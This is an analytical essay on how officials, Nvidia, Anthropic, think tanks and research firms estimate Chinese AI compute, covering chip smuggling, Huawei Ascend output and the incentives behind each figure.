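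Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales*, 2026), and Warren has cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed turned up in Shanghai. At the December hearing, Huang no longer claimed a complete count. He said he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

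The 50,000 unlocated chips are reason to investigate, but not enough to justify adding them all to an estimate of Chinese compute. If all of them went to China, they would add between 50,000 H100e (if none are Blackwells) and 125,000 H100e (if all are), or about 3% to 7% of the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside the country. If they are in Malaysian warehouses, they add nothing. Analysts also can't treat the other 86,000 as permanently accounted for, because servers can be moved after an inspection.

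### Nvidia's best case

The strongest part of Nvidia's compliance record is its June 2025 decision to drop its largest customer in Southeast Asia, well before the government acted. Nvidia gave up revenue by doing so, which makes the decision better evidence of good faith than any statement.

In his testimony, Huang described a global team that reviews potential sales for red flags. Nvidia has added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Huang also wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". That is plausible, given how many companies handle a chip after Nvidia sells it. For instance, a Gigabyte server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, and Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in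 Shanghai was shipped* (2026). When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that the end users were "not my customers". On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Grunewald gives the best reply to this defence. In most of the alleged smuggling cases he reviews, a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear business use for. In the Supermicro case, the servers that reportedly went to one Bangkok firm would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred. A seller can notice an order of that size without tracking every server through the supply chain, though Nvidia may not see the details of orders that customers place with server makers.

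Huang's argument for selling to China doesn't depend on how much smuggling there is. He says America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that a complete ban would push China to develop its own industry. He therefore thinks US companies should compete there with older chips, within limits the government sets, while American buyers get the newest chips first. Senator Katie Britt called that position "totally unacceptable". Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

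They disagree partly about how good the Chinese alternatives are. If Huawei's chips were close substitutes, a ban would reduce Nvidia's sales and deny Chinese labs very little. Black-market prices suggest they aren't, because buyers who could get an equally good domestic chip would not pay a 50% premium for a smuggled B200. The premium is also evidence of smuggling, so it counts against both beliefs that Nvidia would like people to hold.

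Huang can answer that he is talking about the future, and that today's prices can't show how good Huawei's chips will be after several more years without American competition. He may be right, but his warning is then a forecast, and an analyst should keep it out of a count of the chips China has now.

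## What do US officials gain from a high or a low figure?

In 2025, Trump administration officials made two estimates of Huawei's output that are hard to reconcile, but each suited the administration's policy at the time. In June, when the administration was defending its export controls, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, when the administration had just relaxed those controls, officials believed Huawei could make "a few million" in 2026, according to a press report.

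### Who wants which figure

Officials who approve chip sales to China gain if Huawei looks strong, because a sale gives away little if the buyer could get an equally good chip at home. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed H200 sales as a way to compete with Huawei in its home market. Officials who defend the controls gain if Huawei looks weak, because that suggests the controls work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has both interests, since his department enforces the controls and licenses exceptions to them.

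The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, benefits from visible smuggling when it asks for money. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. In his written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he cited the Supermicro indictment and said his officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". Lutnick had told a House subcommittee in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

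Those fines are weak evidence of how many AI chips reach China. Kessler told Congress that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the three settlements he named concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and, in Bosch's case, microelectronics and automotive software.

Smuggling also makes BIS look bad. At the July hearing, members of both parties pressed Kessler about Blackwells that Chinese companies had obtained through loopholes, and about an Entity List that had not grown for eight months, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. The bureau's safest topic is smuggling that it might have stopped, because it can use attempts to justify hiring more agents without conceding that anyone got past the existing ones. In June 2025, Kessler confirmed that attempts at diversion were frequent, according to a summary in Nimitz Tech's *Hearing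 6-12-25* (2025).

A member of Congress who warns of a threat gets attention and support for a bill, and rarely suffers if the threat turns out to be exaggerated. In February 2026 Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee that oversees BIS, opened a hearing with the previous night's Reuters story about DeepSeek. He said Reuters had reported that DeepSeek's model "was trained on illegally smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). Reuters had cited one unnamed official, who said the model was trained on Blackwell chips but would not say how DeepSeek got them. Huizenga did not mention that the claim came from a single official, and he added that the chips were smuggled.

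The House Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by John Moolenaar, wrote in a 2026 report that more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI firms. The figure came from press reports of purchases that Beijing had approved. Grunewald later estimated that about 40,000 had reached the mainland.

But the committee isn't alarmed about Huawei's factories. Its members want tighter controls, so they gain from describing Chinese chipmaking as weak and Chinese smuggling as rampant. Both descriptions can be true, and weak domestic production would give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle.

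### Where the 200,000 came from

Lutnick, who gave the number first, estimated that China could probably make about 200,000 advanced chips, of the kind that train AI or run smartphones, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in Zuhair's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says China Is Far Behind*. That definition is too loose to check the figure against, and the figure would be far too low if it included phone processors.

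On 12 June 2025 Huizenga asked Kessler whether this was the government's formal estimate, and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" Ascends in 2025, and that "most or all" would go to companies in China (Zafar, in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*).

At the hearing, Kessler was defending a BIS budget request of $303 million, which would pay for nearly 200 more enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). His low figure for Huawei, 200,000, made the bureau's controls look effective, and his warning that China was "catching up quickly" supported the request. He may well have believed both. If he had only wanted to frighten Congress into approving the money, a higher figure would have worked better, since one congressman called 200,000 "surprisingly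 small".

Critics of the administration soon used the number against it. After Washington agreed in July to let Nvidia sell H20s again, Moolenaar cited Kessler's estimate to argue that Huawei could not replace those chips. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) contrasted the 200,000 Ascends with "around 14 million AI chips" that US companies were deploying that year. The 14 million looks like a figure in H100e, because the Institute for Progress put US production for 2025 at 13.9 million H100e. If so, Moolenaar was comparing a count of chips with a measure of compute, which would have weakened his case because each Ascend provides less compute than one H100e.

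### Dies, chips and H100-equivalents

In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). It called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000 for 2025, but the two estimates may not be independent, because analysts in this field borrow from each other.

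Before calling Kessler wrong, it is worth checking whether he was counting something else. A 910B contains one logic die, and a 910C contains two. The 805,000 chips therefore contain about 1.46 million dies:

(653,000 × 2) + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million

Confusing dies with chips would have made Kessler's figure too high, so it can't explain why it was low. Converting to H100e doesn't do much to explain the low figure either. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, they would equal 154,000 H100e, compared with about 550,000 for SemiAnalysis's mix.

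A better explanation, suggested by You and colleagues, is that Commerce counted only chips made within China's own supply chain. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in violation of export controls, and Patel and colleagues write that Huawei relied on this stockpile through 2024 and 2025. Chinese factories are also slow. JP Morgan estimated that their dies take around eight months to go from blank wafer to finished Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A count of what Chinese factories could make and finish in 2025 would have left out the many chips Huawei assembled that year from Taiwanese dies.

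Moolenaar's August letter supports this reading, because it describes the 200,000 as chips that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". But they can't have been Chinese throughout. Ascends need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build as stacks of memory chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that the 13 million stacks China had obtained would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was on course to produce only 40,000 stacks in 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis projection that the Institute for Progress cites:

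40,000 ÷ 8 = 5,000 chips

So Kessler's figure makes sense only for chips with Chinese logic dies and mostly foreign memory. Even then it may be too low, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's main chip foundry, to make far more dies in 2025 than 200,000 Ascends would need. It may instead be too high, because *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Commerce could settle the matter by publishing its definition.

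Kessler's answer also covered where the chips would go, so his listeners would naturally have taken 200,000 as the number of Ascends that Chinese companies could expect to get. As an estimate of that number, it was very probably too low by a factor of about four. The difference is around 400,000 H100e, more than a fifth of all the compute that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

There is no good evidence that he meant to mislead, because other estimates were low at the time too. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), by two Epoch AI researchers, reported that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is now twice that target. As late as December, McGuire described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published a figure slightly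 above 800,000 three months earlier. McGuire gave SemiAnalysis's number for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which resembles SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

The official number also found its way into an independent estimate. The Institute for Progress calculated that China's output would be 1% to 4% of US production in 2025. It used five estimates of Huawei's production, including those of Commerce and SemiAnalysis. Dividing by its figure for US production gives almost exactly the same range:

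154,000 ÷ 13.9 million ≈ 1.1% (Commerce)

550,000 ÷ 13.9 million ≈ 4.0% (SemiAnalysis)

An analyst who cites the bottom of that range as support for Kessler's figure may therefore be counting Kessler twice.

The low estimate did little to exaggerate the American lead, but it would seriously distort a count of Chinese chips. Even in McGuire's scenario with 800,000 910Cs, Huawei produced only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025. The House Select Committee on the CCP was still repeating the low estimate in 2026, without mentioning the higher ones.

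### The reasons for selling H200s

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China reportedly relied on a high estimate of Huawei's capabilities. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), citing one person familiar with the deliberations, says he concluded that the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* adds that officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, although Bloomberg had also noted reports of a plan for 600,000.

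The officials compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, with Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells, and reportedly found that the two performed equally well. On paper, that finding if anything slightly understates Huawei's system, since at 8-bit speeds 384 910Cs come to about 300 H100e and 72 Blackwells to about 180. But Huawei's system needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips. Even on generous assumptions, McGuire expects it to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable ones.

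The production estimate is much harder to defend. Two million 910Cs would need about 16 million stacks of HBM, more than the 13 million that China had obtained in total. Huawei had already used many of those. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Smugglers would have had to bring in most of the rest.

An honest official could still have reached "a few million" by looking only at logic dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the advanced dies Chinese factories could produce. The June estimate apparently left out Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies, and the December one seems to have left out its shortage of memory. Each omission supported the policy at the time, but that could be a coincidence, and it isn't known whether the same people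 made both estimates.

Later estimates for 2026 fall between the two. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends, which matches Huawei's own reported shipment forecast. Only about 430,000 would be 910Cs, built with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Half would be the new Ascend 950PR, which avoids the shortage by using a slower kind of memory. Together, the 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

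The Institute for Progress's estimate for 2026 is lower. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it to the Senate (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*) as the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That converts to about 235,000 to 606,000 H100e, or 1% to 2% of US production. This percentage is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because the Institute for Progress divides by the output of all US chip designers and Epoch AI divides by Nvidia's alone. If Epoch AI also divided by the output of all US designers, its Huawei figure would be 3.4%. The rest of the difference is a disagreement about how much Huawei can make, probably because the Institute for Progress published its figure in October 2025, before the slower-memory chip was in mass production.

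| Who made the estimate | Year covered | What it counts | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | Production capacity, undefined | 200,000 or fewer | 154,000 or fewer |
| Blablová and Rahman | 2025 | Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | up to 308,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Chips shipped | 805,000 | about 550,000 |
| Unnamed officials, December 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs Huawei could make | "a few million" | at least 1.5 million |
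| Institute for Progress | 2026 | Compute produced | not given | 235,000–606,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Chips produced | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it got more foreign memory, and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI is right, the number of chips will instead nearly double, though compute will grow by only about 60% because the 950PR is weaker than the 910C. That would make the officials in December right that Huawei's output would rise sharply, even though they seem to have overestimated the number of 910Cs at least fourfold.

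Moolenaar replied within days in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He pointed out that a teardown of the 910C had found key parts made in Taiwan and South Korea, and questioned whether China could make the chip at scale "or even at all". He asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence behind the decision. Moolenaar opposed the sales, but his objection was easy to check and the teardown supports it.

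Officials may have decided for reasons other than Huawei's strength. They also feared that a complete ban would help Huawei by leaving it the whole market, according to The Express Tribune (2025), and the US government was to collect a 25% fee on the chips. That fear doesn't depend on Huawei already being strong. The argument against a complete ban is stronger if Huawei is still weak enough for American competition to hold it back.

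### What secrecy allows

Governments have good reasons to hide how they know things. An official who reveals that an estimate came from an intercepted call may lose the source. But secrecy also protects weak estimates, because outsiders can't tell an official who has seen a factory's production records from one who has only read news reports. Kessler gave Congress his bureau's "assessment" without a method or a range, and the December estimate reached the public through one anonymous person. Secrecy can also hide disagreement, since officials can quote the agency whose estimate supports their case and leave out the others.

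An official's claim is weakest as evidence when it comes from an unnamed briefing, because the official chooses the reporter and the timing, and nobody can hold them to account if the claim turns out to be false. Testimony like Kessler's is better, because witnesses who knowingly lie to Congress can face prosecution and members can ask follow-up questions. The threat of prosecution matters less for forecasts, because an official can make a wrong forecast without lying.

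A specific allegation in an indictment deserves much more weight than an anonymous remark, because prosecutors may have to prove it in court. To get the indictment, they must name the defendants, describe what they did, and persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause to believe it was a crime. If the case goes to trial, the defence can challenge the evidence. Prosecutors still have an interest in making a scheme sound large, though, and a grand jury hears only their side.

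Indictments are less useful for estimating totals, because they cover only the schemes that investigators found and think they can prove. Prosecutors also often describe a scheme by its dollar value. To convert that into compute, an analyst has to assume which chips were in the servers, as Epoch AI did for the Supermicro case.

### The missile gap

US estimates of Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 are a well-documented case of institutional interests affecting a count. After Sputnik's launch in October 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same budget, gave much lower ones. In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated 50 to 100 launchers. The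 Air Force dissented, estimating about 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. Satellite photographs brought the joint estimate down to between 10 and 25 by September, and the true number was about four.

Secrecy prolonged the error. When John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. But until the Soviets shot down a U-2 that May, he couldn't cite the photographs without revealing the flights. Interests were only part of the cause. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted about his missiles, and the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

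The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. Missile launchers are large and stay in one place, so analysts could eventually count them in satellite photographs, but they cannot count the 910Cs inside a building that way. The Air Force's bias was also easy to predict because its interest was steady, whereas Commerce's interest changed within months from showing that its controls worked to justifying the sale of H200s. An analyst therefore has to check what the department was defending when it gave a figure.

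Outsiders can also check official estimates much more easily now than in 1960, when almost all the evidence about Soviet missiles was secret. SemiAnalysis could challenge Kessler's estimate within three months by studying factory capacity and memory shipments.

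## Which way do advocates, US AI labs and paid analysts lean?

Many of the outsiders who check official figures also gain from a particular answer. Think tanks want to win the argument over export controls, American AI labs compete with the Chinese companies they describe, and research firms sell their findings to investors. Supporters and opponents of controls each need a high figure for Chinese compute in some arguments and a low one in others, so an analyst can't assume that supporters' figures are too low, that opponents' are too high, and that the truth lies in between.

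### What each camp needs to be true

People who want Congress to pay for more enforcement have an incentive to make smuggling look large and, if they also argue that the controls work, to make China's total compute look small. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post by the American lab that makes the Claude models, has paragraphs headed "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work" and "Chip Smuggling is a Major Threat". Two researchers argue along similar lines in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They call Huawei's chips uncompetitive and "falling further behind", but they also list ways China got round the controls, including smuggling and the dies TSMC made for Huawei.

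These claims are compatible, because controls can slow China down even if they leak. But an advocate can quote whichever claim suits the occasion, and a reader who sees only that claim will misjudge China's total compute.

Opponents of controls can also find support in either a high or a low estimate of Chinese compute. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) points to a "robust black market" and to Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Both points are strongest if Chinese companies have plenty of compute. The commentary's main argument, "Scarcity fosters innovation", is that Chinese engineers have learned to train models efficiently because the controls left them short of chips. That argument is strongest if Chinese companies have little compute.

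RAND's researchers answer that AI developers everywhere have been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so DeepSeek would have made some of its savings anyway. They add that if a lack of compute produced better research, startups with little compute would lead the field.

An estimate by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also counts against the scarcity argument. In July 2024 he told the Chinese journalist Lily Yu that the best Chinese labs might need four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. The controls had been in force for nearly two years by then, and scarcity had not made Chinese labs more efficient than foreign ones, though DeepSeek may have closed the gap with V3 that December.

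Anthropic used the same estimate to argue that the controls work, but changed its meaning. The company wrote in its blog post that chip restrictions force Chinese companies "to use 2-4x more power" than American ones for similar results. Liang was describing a gap in methods. He said elsewhere in the interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, but he did not blame the ban for the fourfold gap.

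Nvidia, which also opposes tighter controls, stresses how much market share it has lost and how strong its Chinese rivals are. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, as quoted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*. Earlier that year he warned the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Huawei was "rapidly scaling efforts" to build AI data centres in other countries, according to *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025).

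Supporters of export controls want a high figure for legal imports, because it shows that the rules had gaps. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia had sold China an "enormous number" of A800s and H800s in the year before the US banned them. He had no exact count, but noted that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over that period exceeded $9 billion. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the government to close the H20 "loophole" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

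The following month, Anthropic wrote in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that Chinese firms had ordered 1.3 million H20s on top of the 1 million shipped in 2024. Together, those 2.3 million H20s equal only about 345,000 H100e. Many probably never arrived, since ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s in all.

Remote access also bothers supporters. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) welcomed the November rule for closing "a major loophole".

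| Channel | Supporters of controls | Opponents of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | High, to show gaps in the rules: Allen on the "enormous number" of A800s and H800s | Low, to show a lost market: Huang's "95% market share to 0%" |
| Domestic production | Low, to show that China still needs American chips: RAND on Huawei "falling further behind" | High, to show that controls help Chinese rivals: Huang on Huawei "rapidly scaling efforts" |
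| Smuggling | High, to justify enforcement: Anthropic on a "Major Threat" | High, to show that controls fail: Brookings on a "robust black market". Low, to protect sales: Huang's "no evidence" of diversion |
| Remote access | High, to justify new rules: McGuire on "a major loophole" | High, to show that controls miss their target: Brookings on chips used abroad |
| Total | Low, to show that controls work: Anthropic on Chinese training compute growing more slowly than American | Low, to show that scarcity breeds efficiency: Brookings on DeepSeek. High when the argument is that controls have failed |

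Agreement between the two camps is weaker evidence about remote access than about any other channel, because both gain from a high figure and have little reason to correct an exaggeration.

### Lobsters and baby bumps

Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls because they limit the chips available to competitors such as DeepSeek. They might also leave more chips for Anthropic. In a comment defending the Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, the company noted that supply constrained the compute available to American labs.

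The comment and the blog post both mentioned smugglers who hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said it was absurd to think that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travelled that way. It also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Nolan reported. Nvidia stood to lose sales if the government took Anthropic's advice.

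Both incidents happened, but neither involved AI chips. The National (2025) traced the baby-bump story to an article from 2022. The woman had nine iPhones and 202 Intel processors for ordinary PCs inside a false belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*.

In the lobster case, Hong Kong Customs (2023) found 70 "computer display cards" and about 280 kilograms of live lobsters in the boot of a car. HotHardware's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters* identified the cards in the official photographs as Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold on eBay for $45 or less. Anthropic was right that they were Nvidia GPUs, but they were useless for training a modern AI model.

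Anthropic's comment also described "one major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost about 150 times as much, so these were clearly not advanced AI chips either. The operation began in August 2020, more than two years before the first broad controls on advanced AI chips.

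A fraud case in Singapore was much more relevant. According to Anthropic, prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The amount is right, but The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) reports that prosecutors accused the firms of fraudulently supplying servers to Malaysia. Singapore media linked the case to DeepSeek and reported a possible transfer, which Anthropic presented as an allegation by prosecutors.

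Anthropic's general claim was much better than its examples. It also cited The Information's reporting on several smuggling operations that handled deals worth more than $100 million each, and American prosecutors have since brought cases on that scale. Nvidia's reply addressed the two silliest anecdotes but omitted the shell companies, which were the main point. Anthropic did not estimate how many AI chips smugglers had moved, so its submission can support the view that large-scale smuggling existed but does not help estimate the number of chips.

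American technology companies don't all lean the same way. The National reports that Microsoft joined Nvidia in pressing the Trump administration to overhaul the chip rules. Microsoft rents out computing power around the world, so it could lose business if foreign data centres are restricted. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly sells access to its own models.

### How a guess became 50,000 H100s

The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips seems to have entered the debate as one analyst's guess. In late 2024, ChinaTalk published a translation of Yu's interview with Liang, with an introduction that gave SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel's "best guess" that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 Hopper GPUs. ChinaTalk called this "orders of magnitude" more compute than the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek acknowledged. But 10,000 A100s are equivalent to about 3,200 H100e, so even 50,000 of the fastest Hoppers would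 provide only about 16 times as much compute.

In January 2025, as DeepSeek's R1 model was alarming American investors, Alexandr Wang repeated the number on CNBC, saying his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not talk about them because of the export controls. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to American AI labs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" on X. Neither man gave evidence in the remarks that Fortune (2025) quoted.

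Wang may have had his own source. But if he was repeating Patel's guess, he changed it significantly by calling all 50,000 chips H100s. Hoppers also include the H800 and the H20, so he made a mixed, partly legal stock sound faster and entirely banned.

SemiAnalysis objected to this version within days. It wrote that it believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". According to Tom's Hardware, it counted 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and additional H20s. If H20s made up the other 30,000, the total would be:

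10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e

That is about half of what Wang's version implies. Only the 10,000 H100s would have been restricted throughout, though exporting them to China would by itself have been a serious breach of the controls.

SemiAnalysis made a firmer claim about spending, saying it was "confident" that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it, had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. The 50,000 chips would have cost about $1 billion, at $34,000 for each H100 or H800 and $12,000 for each H20 (the average implied by Anthropic's figures for 2024). DeepSeek could therefore have had half as many chips without contradicting the spending claim.

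Readers soon overlooked these differences in confidence. Tom's Hardware called the 50,000 figure "a finding", although SemiAnalysis had written "we believe". An analyst who collected the ChinaTalk introduction, the SemiAnalysis article and the press coverage might think three independent sources agreed, but all three rely on Patel's firm.

The number also fits poorly with the leaked investor transcript of May 2026, according to which DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-series" equivalents. Most of them were newly arrived, which would leave fewer than 10,000 from before that spring. If the transcript is genuine, SemiAnalysis probably overestimated, unless Liang left out chips belonging to High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis counted chips DeepSeek could use, and wrote that the two companies often share computing resources.

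The figure of 50,000 Hopper GPUs is best treated as an informed guess about what DeepSeek and its parent had in early 2025. No known evidence supports the claim that they had 50,000 H100s.

### Analysts who sell their findings

SemiAnalysis sells research, some of it to investors who want to trade on it. Patel (2022), a paid article in *Short Report*, offered subscribers a "potential short opportunity" in one of Nvidia's suppliers. A surprising claim attracts more subscribers than a dull one, but customers who lose money on bad research can cancel. Neither incentive favours a high figure for China over a low one. SemiAnalysis's correction of the H100 story made its own estimate less dramatic, which is a point in its favour.

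Culper Research, a short-seller, has a more direct interest. Short-sellers borrow shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. On 13 May 2026 Culper Research (2026) announced that it had shorted Nvidia, and alleged that China drove over 20% of the company's compute revenue in fiscal 2026, the year to late January 2026. It said it was "likely to immediately transact" in the shares after publishing, so it could profit from a brief price fall even if its claim later proved wrong.

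Culper's 20% includes both illegal diversion and sales to Southeast Asian companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, a practice that was generally legal at the time. Culper did not say how much each contributed, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling and can't be converted into a number of chips in China. Fiscal 2026 also began before Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, so a full-year figure may include some openly reported sales to China.

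The deals that Culper names don't add up to 20% either. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected $54 billion of revenue in a single quarter of that fiscal year, so $100 billion is a cautious guess for a whole year of compute revenue. A fifth of that is $20 billion. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, imported $4.6 billion of products over 14 months. Culper adds $2.5 billion for the Supermicro case, although Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, puts the servers in that scheme at about $510 million. Giga Computing, a server maker, exported another $500 million or so, some of which went to Speedmatrix and may already be in its total:

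4.6 + 2.5 + 0.5 = $7.6 billion

The total stays below $12 billion even if it includes the full $4.3 billion for a Malaysian data centre where Megaspeed is reportedly one of the main customers. Some of that money went to server makers and builders instead of Nvidia. Culper says these deals are only part of the trade, which may be true, but the rest of the 20% then depends heavily on people's opinions.

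One of those people was a former Nvidia employee who put the Chinese share of the data-centre business at "20% to 40%", according to Hedge Fund Alpha's repost of Culper's text. Another was Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson, who estimated in mid-2025 that at least 25% of Nvidia's chips ultimately served Chinese demand. Culper chose the bottom of this range, which makes its claim easier to defend. Nvidia's accounts don't show the actual Chinese share, because the company sorted these sales by billing address. In the quarter it reported in August 2025, customers billed in China paid $2.8 billion and those billed in Singapore paid $10.1 billion, according to Fortune.

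Culper's work on who financed whom is much stronger, because it cites documents others can look up. Malaysian filings show that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral to Apex Enterprise Solutions in June 2024, and Singapore filings list Alibaba as Apex's parent. Six months after Culper's report, the US government put both Apex and Megaspeed on the Entity List. McGuire, citing The New York Times, names the server maker Aivres as one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, as Culper had.

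Culper has less support for its claim that Megaspeed installed "dummy servers" in a data centre while diverting the real ones. It attributes the claim to one unnamed source. The data centre's operator reportedly dropped Megaspeed as a tenant but would not say why.

Nvidia's share price can't be used to test any of this. The shares rose on the day of the report, according to Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research’s Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?*. Hong (2026) reported in *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* that they were 27.9% below their May peak by mid-November. But Huang had just resigned over his personal conduct, so investors could have sold for that reason without believing the 20% figure.

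Culper's record is mixed by the same measure. Shares in the seven companies it targeted in 2026 had fallen by about 20% on average by 12 November, but the shares it has shorted since 2021 had fallen by only 3% on average by the end of each campaign. People and companies named in two of its earlier reports are suing it over claims they say are false. Those cases are pending, so they don't show that Culper was wrong, but the risk of being sued gives it some reason to check its facts.

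Warren quoted the 20% claim to Nvidia within three weeks, saying that it came from a short-seller and keeping the part about Southeast Asian intermediaries. Many people who repeated the 50,000 figure were less careful. Supporters of controls can cite the 20% claim to demand enforcement, and opponents can cite it as evidence that the controls failed.

### Who pays the think tanks

Brookings discloses beneath its commentary that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are "general, unrestricted donors", and says that donations don't influence its findings. Three of those companies rent out AI chips and could gain foreign customers if the controls were loosened, which is consistent with the commentary's criticism of them. But all four also build AI models that compete with Chinese ones. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so it funds both an institution that published a case against the controls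 and a lab that lobbies to tighten them.

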